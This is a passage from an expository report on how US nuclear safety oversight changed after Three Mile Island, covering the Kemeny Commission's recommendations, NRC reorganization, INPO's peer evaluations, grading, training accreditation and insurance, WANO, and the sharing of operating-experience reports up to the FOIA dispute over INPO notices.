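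Many in Congress had wanted the commission to go further. The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* (1979) reported criticism from Morris Udall, the chairman of the House Interior Committee, who had opposed a moratorium before the accident and was now leaning toward one. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts told the commissioners that they had ended "with a whimper and not a bang" and were proposing to repair a faulty car while it was still moving.

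Markey then proposed an amendment in the House that would have stopped new construction permits for six months. The House rejected it by 254 to 135, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979). The Senate had voted down a similar amendment by 57 to 34 on July 17, while the commission was still at work. Carter's administration had opposed the Senate amendment, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979).

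The NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits on its own, which limited the practical effect of the votes. The agency extended its pause to operating licenses while it worked out what to require of new plants. Carter endorsed the pause in December but asked the agency to end it within six months. In February 1980 the NRC allowed the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to start up at low power.

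### One administrator or five commissioners

The commission's most drastic proposal was to abolish the NRC as an independent agency with five commissioners and replace it with an executive branch agency run by a single presidential appointee. A member told Time that a group delays decisions while it searches for something everyone can accept, whereas a single director "can't pass the buck in an emergency". The members were unanimous, but Taylor wanted one person in charge only if an independent committee watched over both the agency and the industry and reported to the public in plain English.

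Senior members of Congress were skeptical from the first day. Hart did not want to lose the range of opinion of several commissioners. Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York thought the problem was the staff, most of whom had come from the old Atomic Energy Commission. Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the agency, said it would make little difference whether one person or five ran it if nothing else changed. These doubts were reasonable, because most of the Kemeny Commission's findings about the NRC concerned shallow operator standards, unanalyzed reports and unresolved safety questions, which one administrator could have neglected just as easily as five. The Kemeny Commission did, however, have good evidence that five people were slow to act in an emergency.

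In reply to a letter of November 10, 1979, the NRC considered every recommendation necessary and feasible except the one to reorganize the agency. Carter also chose to keep the commissioners. On December 7, he promised instead to strengthen the chairman's powers and to bring in a new chairman from outside the agency (Carter, 1979, *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report*).

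On March 27, 1980, Carter sent Congress a reorganization plan that dealt with the confusion over who should decide during an accident. The chairman would direct the agency's daily work and take charge in a nuclear emergency, but would still follow policy set by all five commissioners (Carter, *Message of the President*, 1980). In May, Carter amended the plan to give the other commissioners more say in choosing senior staff (Carter, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1*, 1980). The plan took effect later that year.

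The promised chairman from outside the agency never took office under Carter. Carter removed Joseph Hendrie as chairman in December 1979 and made another sitting commissioner, John Ahearne, temporary chairman. The following July, Carter (1980) announced in *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman* that Carnesale, a Harvard professor, would see that the agency fully carried out the commission's recommendations. The Senate did not confirm Carnesale before Carter left office, and Hendrie briefly returned as chairman in the spring of 1981.

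### Plans, operators and instruments

Most of the other recommendations met little opposition, though the NRC often changed them as it put them into practice.

The commission wanted each plant to analyze several kinds of accident and prepare an emergency response to each. The NRC had required planning only for a "low population zone", which at Three Mile Island reached two miles from the plant. During the accident, officials had discussed evacuating people as far as twenty miles away. Shortly before the commission reported, the House had rejected an amendment that would have required a state evacuation plan for new licenses. In 1980 Congress and the NRC made emergency plans a condition of a license, and Carter gave the new Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead role in emergencies outside plant grounds. But the NRC again set a standard zone, of about ten miles, around every large plant,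 which was simpler than the commission's proposal and took less account of each site.

The commission also asked for regional stocks of potassium iodide, which keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Federal agencies declined for two decades to require such stocks for the general public, and the NRC did not require states to consider them until 2001. In 1980 the NRC began writing a rule to put new plants far from cities, as the commission had proposed, but set it aside at a time when utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

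The agency acted faster on operator qualifications. It raised the passing grade on its examination to 80 percent overall and required at least 70 percent in every section, so a candidate who failed the section on emergency procedures could no longer pass the examination. It also required every shift to include an adviser with engineering training. The commission had wanted operators to study first at government-accredited training institutions. Instead, the utilities kept their own training programs, and INPO came to accredit them.

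The NRC required utilities to review their control room layouts and install a display of the most important measurements, much as Haggerty had urged. Carter ordered the agency to speed up its program of stationing a federal inspector at every plant. The NRC had also set up an office to study operating experience, with Carlyle Michelson as its first director. Before the accident, the agency had passed over his analysis of small leaks.

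In October 1979 the NRC proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000 for violations connected with the accident. This was the most the law allowed, but it was tiny compared with the owners' losses. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation.

### What the commission asked of the industry

The commission did not believe that stricter regulation would be enough. A company could meet every government requirement and still run an unsafe plant, as Metropolitan Edison's training program had shown. It therefore said that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It wanted a program that set standards for management, quality assurance and operating practice, with independent evaluations of how well each plant met them. The utilities had already announced INPO, and the commission suggested that INPO "or some similar organization"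 might run the program.

The commission also asked the industry to collect and analyze operating experience from every plant, send the results quickly to those who needed them, including abroad, and make any necessary changes by realistic deadlines. Each utility was to have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. Managers of utilities and suppliers were to insist on early answers to safety questions, set deadlines for those answers, penalize people who missed them, and make sure the answers reached everyone affected. Under such a rule, Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox could not have sat unresolved for a year.

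The commission warned that state regulators could discourage safety improvements by delaying or denying utilities' requests to recover the cost through their rates, and it asked regulators to take this into account. It also suggested paying senior operators enough to attract better candidates.

Babbitt thought the commission had asked too little of the industry. About forty utilities ran reactors, and the NRC had assumed that any company that wanted a reactor could have one. Utilities were local monopolies, so badly managed ones did not go out of business. Babbitt wanted somebody to decide which companies were fit to operate reactors, and pointed to a proposal by the physicist Alvin Weinberg to hand all nuclear generation to a few specialized organizations. The commission did not take this up. It said that companies should have to demonstrate competence before receiving an operating license,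 but for companies already licensed, it proposed only periodic checks by the regulator.

The commission also did not give any government agency the task of approving the industry's standards or checking how well the industry enforced them. The closest it came was the oversight committee that Taylor had wanted, which was to report on the progress of both the industry and the regulator. Carter created one in March 1980 with Babbitt as its chairman, but the next administration let it lapse. After that, no public body had the job of judging INPO's work toward the commission's goal.

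### The Rogovin inquiry

The NRC had commissioned its own investigation from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, whose group published *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public* in January 1980. The group wrote that the NRC was not so much badly managed as not managed at all. Like the Kemeny Commission, it found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, and it recommended a single administrator to head the agency.

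The group also addressed Babbitt's question and concluded that the evidence did not show that Metropolitan Edison had deliberately withheld information from the NRC. Its assessment of the reactor was more alarming than the Kemeny Commission's. The group calculated that a substantial amount of fuel would have started to melt if the crew had left the block valve open for another thirty to sixty minutes. In fact, much of the core did melt, but the containment held, as Pigford and the commission's staff had predicted it would in a meltdown.

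In September 1980 GAO compared eight investigations of the accident. Most blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures, which gives equipment a larger share of the blame than the Kemeny Commission's best-known phrase suggests. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The investigators worked for the president, Congress and the NRC, so their agreement is some evidence for their findings, although they drew on much of the same testimony.

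### Nader's criticism

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had taken Kemeny's logic course at Princeton in the 1950s, or at least knew its reputation for precision, and found little of that precision in the commission's work. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he argued that the commission had carefully written its report to avoid clear answers. The reaction was evidence of this, as Congress praised the report, the industry was relieved, and opponents of nuclear power found their criticisms confirmed. Representative Richard Cheney of Wyoming had noticed the same thing within a day of the report's release.

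Nader's main complaint was that the commission had not recommended a moratorium on new plants. It had said that fundamental changes were necessary and that "business as usual" would prevent them, and Nader thought only a moratorium would have forced the changes through. A majority of the commissioners had favored one in some form, and Nader blamed Kemeny for failing to negotiate a version they could all support.

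This is partly fair, because two proposals fell one vote short and a chairman who wanted a halt might have found a compromise between them. But Kemeny voted for a moratorium, said publicly that he regretted its defeat, and published the count. The condition on new licenses was also stronger in one respect than what Nader wanted from the commission's divided majority. The majority's proposals would have stopped construction permits, which hardly any utility was still seeking, while the condition applied to operating licenses, which dozens of reactors under construction would soon need. The condition's weakness was that it let the NRC, whose judgment the commission had just condemned, decide when a plant had met it.

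Nader also thought the commission had read its mandate too narrowly by not asking whether other sources of energy should replace nuclear power. The executive order supports Kemeny on this point, because it required the commission to base its recommendations on its findings, and the commission had not studied the cost or safety of coal, conservation or any other alternative. Nader's criticism of the commission's distinction between people and equipment was stronger, for the reasons Weaver and Haggerty had given at the hearing. But the commission did not apply that distinction strictly, since it also called for redesigned control rooms.

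Nader's last objection was that the commission proposed reorganizing the regulator without making it accountable to the public. The commission did not recommend funding for citizens' groups to take part in licensing hearings or protection for employees who reported dangers. It did propose a special counsel within the agency to press safety issues at hearings, and the oversight committee was meant to keep the public informed, but neither would have helped an NRC inspector like James Creswell get his concerns heard.

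## How INPO inspects, rates and trains

The utilities began planning INPO within weeks of the accident, months before the Kemeny Commission told the industry to police itself. Many later accounts reverse the order. Claims Journal (2010), for example, reported that INPO was formed on the commission's recommendation. But the commission called INPO "recently created" in its report of October 30, 1979, and suggested only that INPO "may be an appropriate vehicle" for the program the commission wanted.

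### From announcement to first inspection

In April 1979 the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, set up a committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response to the accident. A second committee, under the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade group, recommended an institute to improve how utilities ran their plants. Selby, who ran the Michigan utility Consumers Power, thought nuclear energy was "on trial, probably for its life", as he put it in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*.

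Four industry groups announced the institute on June 28, according to Mattson's *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (1979). Mattson led the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident and supported the institute. In August the planners still had to convince some 250 utility chief executives that it would be useful, so they held regional meetings. On September 5 they sent the NRC's chairman a draft of their plan. The utilities formally created INPO in December.

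The idea for INPO came from the utilities, but INPO says the Kemeny Commission helped influence the industry's decision. This is fair, since the commission was already at work while the executives were planning, and they could expect it to ask what the industry would do. The commission's endorsement, which Carter repeated in December, also made it harder for a utility to stay out. Two of the commissioners, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford, later joined INPO's advisory council of outside experts.

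The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, the draft the planners circulated that September, proposed a staff of about 200 and a budget of $11 million a year. Small teams would visit every plant, probably once a year, and compare it with "benchmarks for excellence". INPO would also accredit training, study operating experience and keep a list of experts and equipment that a utility could call on in an emergency.

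INPO's leaders described their progress to the NRC at a public meeting on March 11, 1980, which is transcribed in the agency's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee of Duke Power, the chairman of INPO's board, said the industry had mistakenly equated safety with regulatory compliance. The board had considered 107 candidates for president and chosen Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral. Wilkinson had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, the *Nautilus*, and, according to Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018), the first nuclear-powered surface ship.

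Wilkinson brought the Navy's approach to inspections to INPO. He told the NRC that a manager who set the standard at 90 percent would not get even 90 percent, and that Navy inspection teams became much better with practice. INPO would base its benchmarks on the best performance it found anywhere in the industry, and raise them as plants improved. But Wilkinson could not remove the head of a utility, whereas the Navy could remove a captain whose ship failed an inspection.

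INPO then had thirty-six people, eleven of them on loan from utilities, in temporary offices north of Atlanta. It had completed one trial evaluation and was about to start a second, at the Farley plant in Alabama. Members paid dues based on points, with one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A point cost about $39,000, so a company with a single reactor owed a little under $100,000 a year. Fifty-four of the sixty-four eligible companies had already paid, and none had refused. Before the accident, most of the industry had neglected a failure database that cost each plant about half as much to run as those single-reactor dues.

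The budget reached $81.6 million by 2007 and $99 million by 2010, rising several times faster than inflation. The size of the staff has been fairly stable in recent decades. INPO had about 360 people in 2007, including those on loan, and *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) gives 300 on the staff and about 60 on loan. INPO matches utilities' salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do, so it can hire people who know as much about running a reactor as those they inspect.

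The members also control INPO. In 2007 its board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. Outsiders can advise the board through the advisory council, but the council cannot overrule it. INPO's independence therefore depends on whether the board's executives worry more about a bad plant at another company than about a bad report on one of their own plants.

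### Five or six weeks at one plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest outside description of an INPO evaluation. President Obama appointed the commission after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and it studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time of the study, INPO sent a team of about twenty people to each of the country's sixty-six nuclear sites about every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, another third were utility employees on loan for eighteen to twenty-four months, and the rest were peers lent by other utilities for that one visit.

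The work took five to six weeks. For the first two, the team studied data the plant had sent. It then spent two weeks on site, a week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and sometimes another week going over the report with INPO's president.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists what the evaluators examined. They reviewed individual departments, such as operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection, and matters that cut across departments, including how managers led the plant and whether it learned from its mistakes. They also watched a crew handle simulated emergencies, which bears directly on what went wrong at Three Mile Island, and where possible observed the real reactor starting up or shutting down. A senior industry executive advised the team, and an employee of the host utility could join it.

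Team members compared what they saw with written performance objectives, which INPO drafted with the industry's help. These described good performance broadly and were often more demanding than the NRC's rules. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes. This left more to the evaluators' judgment, so the quality of the peers borrowed from other plants mattered a great deal. A visiting senior reactor operator could tell whether a crew understood a procedure or was merely following it. An inspector who checked only the NRC's written rules would have passed Metropolitan Edison's training program in 1979.

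The peers also take home what they learn. Wilkinson argued in 1980 that lending a good operator to INPO was an investment, because the operator would come back having seen "the good and the bad" at many plants. Utilities lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. James Ellis, then INPO's president, put the total since INPO's founding at about 13,000, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

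At the exit meeting, the team presented its findings to the utility's chief executive. It described strengths and "areas for improvement" and discussed the plant's attitude to safety. The evaluators could also raise suspicions they could not yet support with firm evidence, so that the chief executive might deal with a problem before it affected the plant's performance. The utility then had to write down what it would do about each area for improvement. Its answers went into the final report, and the next team checked whether the changes had worked.

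Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told members at Nine Mile Point, a plant in New York State, about one such visit. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following jobs in every department. At the exit meeting they named five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the final report was due a month or two later.

Between full evaluations, smaller teams look at parts that are causing problems across the industry. From 1999 to 2003, for example, the number of main generator failures that interrupted production or prolonged a shutdown doubled, and in 2004 INPO began sending specialists to inspect the generators. It made fifty-four such review visits in 2006. INPO also evaluates the headquarters of companies that own several plants, which often make the decisions about money and staff. The NRC does not usually examine how a utility's head office is run.

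INPO has since changed the timetable. In a trial at Prairie Island in Minnesota, the full team spent one week at the plant and a second in Atlanta, reviewing its material and starting the report. A smaller group returned in the third week to check the findings, according to USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019). INPO now also monitors every plant continuously, using data they all report in the same form. It sorts plants into four groups by how much attention they need. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that just under 70 percent were in the group needing the least, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030.

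### Grades in a private room

Each evaluation also produces a grade. The grades grew out of a meeting in 1983, when INPO gave every chief executive a set of indicators for each plant, including its own overall judgment of the plant's performance. The executives wanted to know more precisely where they stood, so the board agreed that INPO should make such a judgment after every evaluation and give it privately to the chief executive. INPO later turned the judgment into a number from 1, which means excellent, to 5, which means that the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced and the plant is expected to shut down.

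Around 2010, about 40 percent of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO noted in 2007 that the number of plants in the top two groups had stayed fairly constant even though its standards had risen substantially. The grades are therefore a poor measure of whether the industry has become safer. They show which plants are behind the others, which chief executives need to know to press the weakest.

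INPO puts pressure on chief executives at an annual conference, usually in November. Its president takes them into a private room, without their staff, and reveals the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain on the spot what went wrong and what the company is doing about it. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO names only the plants with a 1, the top grade, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

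Michael Morris, who headed American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always had a clear picture of the company's two reactors in Michigan and a less clear one of two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. Attendance at the meeting on evaluations was compulsory. Morris was praising an organization he belonged to, but his account suggests that the meeting gives chief executives a reason to learn about a reactor's problems before they have to answer for them in front of twenty-five others.

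When an NRC commissioner asked Wilkinson in March 1980 what would happen to the results of an inspection, he said INPO was still working this out but expected the written results to be "part of the public record". By 2007 INPO and its members had agreed to keep evaluation reports confidential and to avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read their reports on site, and it tells the NRC about serious problems. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure that somebody reports it.

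Confidentiality probably makes the evaluations more candid. Plant staff have less reason to hide a weakness from a visiting peer if the finding will not appear in a newspaper or a court case, and evaluators can raise suspicions they cannot prove. But people who live near a plant cannot see its grade, and independent researchers cannot easily check whether poor grades predict accidents. Both groups have to rely on the NRC, which can read INPO's reports.

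If a utility ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive, then its board of directors if necessary. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. It has used the earlier steps, most famously at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the late 1980s.

### Accredited training

INPO has a more formal role in training. In 1985 the utilities set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which INPO runs, to improve their training programs. Accreditation covers the programs for reactor operators and their supervisors, and for the technicians, mechanics, electricians, chemists and engineers who support them.

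A plant first evaluates its own training program, with advice from INPO. A team of INPO staff and people from other utilities then visits to compare the program with written objectives. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to award or renew accreditation, put the program on probation, or withdraw its approval. Five members sit on each case, and no more than two may come from utilities. The others come from universities, from training programs in other industries, or from a list of NRC nominees. INPO organizes the board's work but has no vote. In 2007 a program had to renew its accreditation every four years, and now it must do so every six.

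The NRC relies on this system to enforce its own training rule. Place told Gallier that accreditation was the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation, and that the NRC reviews the process each year to confirm that it meets the rule's intent. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

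This makes accreditation the part of INPO closest to supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body makes and enforces rules under a government agency that must approve them. The NRC can observe some plant evaluations and read the results, but it does not approve INPO's performance objectives or grades. If the accrediting board became lenient, the NRC would have an annual opportunity to notice and a rule to enforce, but it would have to find leniency in the plant evaluations through its own inspections.

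### The insurer that reads the reports

Price-Anderson insurance covered only claims by the public, so after the accident the industry created a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, to help utilities with their own losses. It is now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

The planners had wanted to connect the insurer to INPO from the start, and told Mattson in August 1979 that they expected a utility to need INPO membership to join the insurance plan. The arrangement was less settled by March 1980. Jack Pfister, an INPO director, told the NRC that the insurance was a separate matter, while Lee said INPO would ultimately certify which companies were eligible. The proposed policy would start paying six months after an accident, at up to $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second. A utility could therefore collect at most about $156 million,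 less than a third of the lowest estimate of what Three Mile Island's owner would spend on replacement power.

NEIL later extended its cover to decontamination and damage to the plant. By 2010 it required its members to belong to INPO or to show that they had arranged equally good oversight. No company had ever tried the second option, and the oil spill commission believed that NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping any utility that left INPO. NEIL's staff can read the evaluation reports at INPO's office, and plants with the best grades pay lower premiums.

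The oil spill commission called this a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's advice. That description seems to fit the threat to a company's insurance better than the discount. The estimated premium in 1980 was only about $1.7 million a year for each reactor, so if later premiums were similar, a discount would be a modest sum for a large utility. A company that lost its insurance would bear the whole cost of wrecking its own reactor. The insurer also has its own money at stake in the accuracy of INPO's grades, because if INPO graded a dangerous plant too generously, the other policyholders would be undercharging it for the risk.

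### Why one utility cares about another's reactor

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of why utilities would submit to oversight by their peers. Rees, a scholar of regulation, considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, utilities believed that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each was a hostage to the worst operator in the industry. This condition is often called shared fate.

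An invented example shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that fifty utilities each own one reactor. An accident would cost the reactor's owner $2 billion and each of the other forty-nine $500 million through new rules, delays and lost public support. A precaution that costs $10 million would reduce the chance of an accident at one plant by 0.001.

The precaution is worth 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million, to the owner, who would not pay $10 million for it. An accident would also cost the other forty-nine a total of $24.5 billion, bringing the industry's loss to $26.5 billion. The precaution is therefore worth 0.001 × $26.5 billion, or $26.5 million, to the industry, well over twice its cost.

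Shared fate is not enough by itself to make the owner take the precaution. If all fifty utilities take it, each spends $10 million and gains $26.5 million: $2 million from its own greater safety and $24.5 million from everyone else's. A utility that leaves the precaution to the others spends nothing and still gains $24.5 million, so it ends up $8 million better off than if it had taken part. The industry therefore needs to find out which companies are skipping precautions and make doing so cost them more than $8 million. INPO's evaluations identify those companies, and the chief executives' meeting, the insurer and the threat of suspension are meant to impose the cost.

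The example also helps explain why the utilities acted in 1979 and not earlier. For years, an accident at one company's reactor could have hurt them all, and since 1975 the law had been moving them toward sharing the cost of one another's accidents. But few executives seem to have expected another company's accident to cost them much until they saw one. Lee told the NRC in 1980 that the utilities "now clearly understand our interdependence". The calculation leaves out harm to the public, however. Even an industry that perfectly protected its common interest might spend too little on safety if other people would bear much of the damage.

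Neil Gunningham and Rees, in their 1997 article *Industry Self-Regulation*, also emphasized that self-regulation tends to work better when a government regulator backs it up. A utility that defies INPO knows that INPO can tell the NRC what it has found, and that the NRC can order the plant to shut down. On this view, peer pressure is effective partly because of that threat.

Two failures that the oil spill commission described support this. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, the SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. The second failure involved electric utilities themselves, which had opposed federal rules on the toxic ash from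 coal-fired plants and followed a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Neither case isolates the effect of a regulator, since the banks and the ash program also lacked anything like INPO's inspections. But the ash spill shows that an industry's experience of policing its reactors does not always carry over to its other plants.

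INPO's reputation could now be weakening the NRC's role. Ho Nieh, the agency's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans to reduce NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Gunningham and Rees were right, this reasoning is risky, because some of that strength may come from the inspections the agency would cut.

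### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The argument for shared fate now applied internationally, since governments and voters elsewhere reconsidered nuclear power because of a Soviet reactor quite unlike their own. In May 1989 delegates from twenty-nine countries met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Walter Marshall, who led Britain's largest utility, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy, hosted the meeting.

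WANO adopted much of INPO's method. Teams of experienced people from several countries visit a plant, compare it with common objectives and report what they find, and members share accounts of failures. The first of these peer reviews took place in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary. WANO had not required its members to undergo the reviews until 2006, and by 2010 every commercial nuclear plant had received at least one. INPO, by contrast, had begun trial evaluations within a year of Three Mile Island. WANO had to win over companies and state agencies under many governments, and no worldwide regulator could close a plant that refused.

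WANO's Atlanta center shares INPO's headquarters and covers plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, along with some in China. According to INPO, as of 2007 each American plant received a WANO peer review in place of an INPO evaluation about every six years, with foreign operators on the team. INPO also lends staff to WANO's offices abroad and is helping WANO adopt continuous monitoring.

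WANO now has about 130 members, which operate some 460 reactors. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities left WANO's Moscow center for its Paris center, and INPO sent people to help the Paris center with the extra plants. WANO is also developing a center in Shanghai, where an INPO employee is working.

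## How plants share reports of their failures

INPO's evaluators visit each plant only every couple of years, and equipment can fail between visits, so INPO also set up the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) to circulate accounts of failures. SEE-IN was meant to identify precursors (less harmful events that follow the same path as a later accident), such as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, and to get the lessons to every plant in time to prevent the accident. INPO keeps these accounts from the public, although the NRC publishes its own reports on many of the same events. A consumer group sued for INPO's reports in 1984, and the case lasted until 1993.

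### What a plant must report, and to whom

The law requires a plant to report serious failures to the NRC. Depending on the event, the plant has one, four or eight hours to notify the agency, according to an NRC training manual. It must then send a written account, called a licensee event report, which was due within 30 days in 1990 and is now due within 60. Two examples of reportable events in NRC guidance are serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers and an unanalyzed condition that significantly reduces safety.

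Anyone can read the licensee event reports. According to the NRC's *Events Assessment*, specialists at headquarters review them for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, and arrange inspections with the regional offices. If other plants might have the same problem, the agency can send a public notice to the industry. GAO's auditors found no such system in January 1979.

INPO requires its members to report to it, although the law does not. But after Three Mile Island the NRC required every utility to have a procedure for learning from events at other companies' plants and passing the lessons on to its operators. A utility working alone would have had to screen several thousand reports a year from American plants. The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program* (1982), a letter sent to all the utilities that March, endorsed SEE-IN as a way to keep them from all screening the same reports. INPO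 would screen events from American and foreign plants, and each utility could concentrate on its own events and the ones INPO sent it.

The letter "strongly encouraged" utilities to take part but did not order them to. It also left each utility responsible for handling the notices it received, which still required a procedure for getting the information to the right people and turning recommendations into changes at the plant. Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox had failed at this step.

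### From thousands of events to a few notices

INPO's engineers decided which events were significant and then asked workers at the plant what had happened and why. The fullest public description of the notices that followed is in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 1991), an appeals court opinion that lists three grades. An Operation and Maintenance Reminder covered a lesser problem and how one plant had fixed it. A Significant Event Report described a more serious event, its possible causes and effects, and INPO's analysis. For the most important lessons, INPO wrote a Significant Operating Event Report, a more detailed follow-up with recommendations on design, construction and operation that applied to many plants.

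Every member received all three, as did the industry's insurer and the suppliers and foreign utilities that took part in INPO's programs. A vendor received any notice that mentioned one of its products. The NRC got copies under an agreement signed in 1982. Each notice carried a warning that the recipient could make no more than ten copies and could not publish the contents without INPO's consent.

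A report's grade determines how much freedom a plant has in responding. INPO's international counterpart, WANO, uses nearly the same names for its grades, and WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains how the grades differ. Members are expected to carry out the recommendations in a top-grade report, and peer review teams later judge whether the changes have worked. Reports one grade down are advisory, and members should study the lessons and act on those that apply to them. In the United States, INPO's evaluators make the same check on top-grade recommendations, so a plant that ignores one may have to explain why at the exit meeting and may receive a worse evaluation grade.

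INPO has since replaced the old names with a single series of INPO Event Reports, numbered from Level 1, the most urgent, to Level 4.

### The notice after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. INPO sent American plants a Level 1 notice four days later, while the accident was still going on. Nobody yet had a full account of the causes, so INPO asked each plant to check its own defenses and reply in writing. Staff had to confirm that their equipment and procedures for severe accidents were ready for use, and that they could handle a flood or a complete loss of alternating-current power. They also had to walk through the plant looking for fire and flood equipment that an earthquake might disable.

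Later that month the NRC told its own inspectors to check almost the same four things. The NRC's *Follow-Up Inspection Reports at US Plants* lists the results plant by plant, so people living near Browns Ferry or Beaver Valley could look them up. At some plants, pumps had failed to run when tested, or emergency equipment was missing or in use for other work. The plants' answers to INPO stayed private. INPO can choose to publish, and it later released a narrative and timeline of the accident (INPO 11-005).

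The response to Fukushima shows how fast the system can move, but it was an easy case because every plant manager in the country had seen the accident on television. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse damaged nothing, and an analyst would have had to recognize its importance among thousands of other reports. Even good systems miss some events like this. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, noted in a 2015 guide that investigators often find that earlier experience could have prevented an event.

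### Records of broken equipment

INPO also took over the component-failure database, which utilities had neglected in the 1970s. In 1980 the NRC had invited comments on a plan to make reporting to the database compulsory, much as President Carter had asked. The NRC shelved the plan after INPO agreed to run and pay for the database. INPO introduced a new version in 1997 and has replaced it more than once since, eventually combining records of equipment failures and other events.

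An engineer whose pump has failed can use INPO's equipment records to see whether the same model has failed elsewhere, and why. The NRC combines the same records with licensee event reports to estimate how often components fail. It uses the estimates in its models of accident risk and publishes industry averages, so some of what plants tell INPO in confidence reaches the public, but without the name of the plant.

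INPO now uses artificial intelligence to label incoming events by keyword, which makes trends easier to spot. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that INPO's ten-year plan, begun in 2020, aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors of something worse. Place said the industry had beaten its target every year. That would be good evidence that sharing reports, or something else, is reducing these events, but outsiders cannot check his claim because INPO defines the events, counts them and keeps the data.

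In the same January 2026 interview, Place described plans for an industry-wide language model that would draw on more than forty years of INPO's data, the NRC's records, and material from two other industry bodies, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. That August, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which it had developed with all three industry bodies. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported that plants had tried it for six months, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. One part of NIVA answers questions about rules, standards and technical reports. Another, the Operating Experience Assistant, searches past events by meaning as well as by keyword and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results. A third, for troubleshooting,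 was still in development.

Searching by meaning could help with the kind of problem that the operators failed to understand in 1979. An engineer could describe a pressurizer that fills while the pressure falls, and find earlier cases without knowing the terms used to report them. But the engineer has to think to search. Dunn already knew about the earlier case, and NIVA would not have helped him get the instructions changed.

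### The case for secrecy and the case against

As a side effect of the 1982 agreement, the NRC's copies of INPO's notices became government records, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 of the Act allows an agency to withhold confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group Ralph Nader had founded, asked the NRC for the notices. The agency refused under Exemption 4, and the group sued.

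Courts then followed a 1974 test that treated business information as confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm its supplier's competitive position. INPO did not claim competitive harm, so the dispute was about whether letting the public read the notices would harm the NRC's interests.

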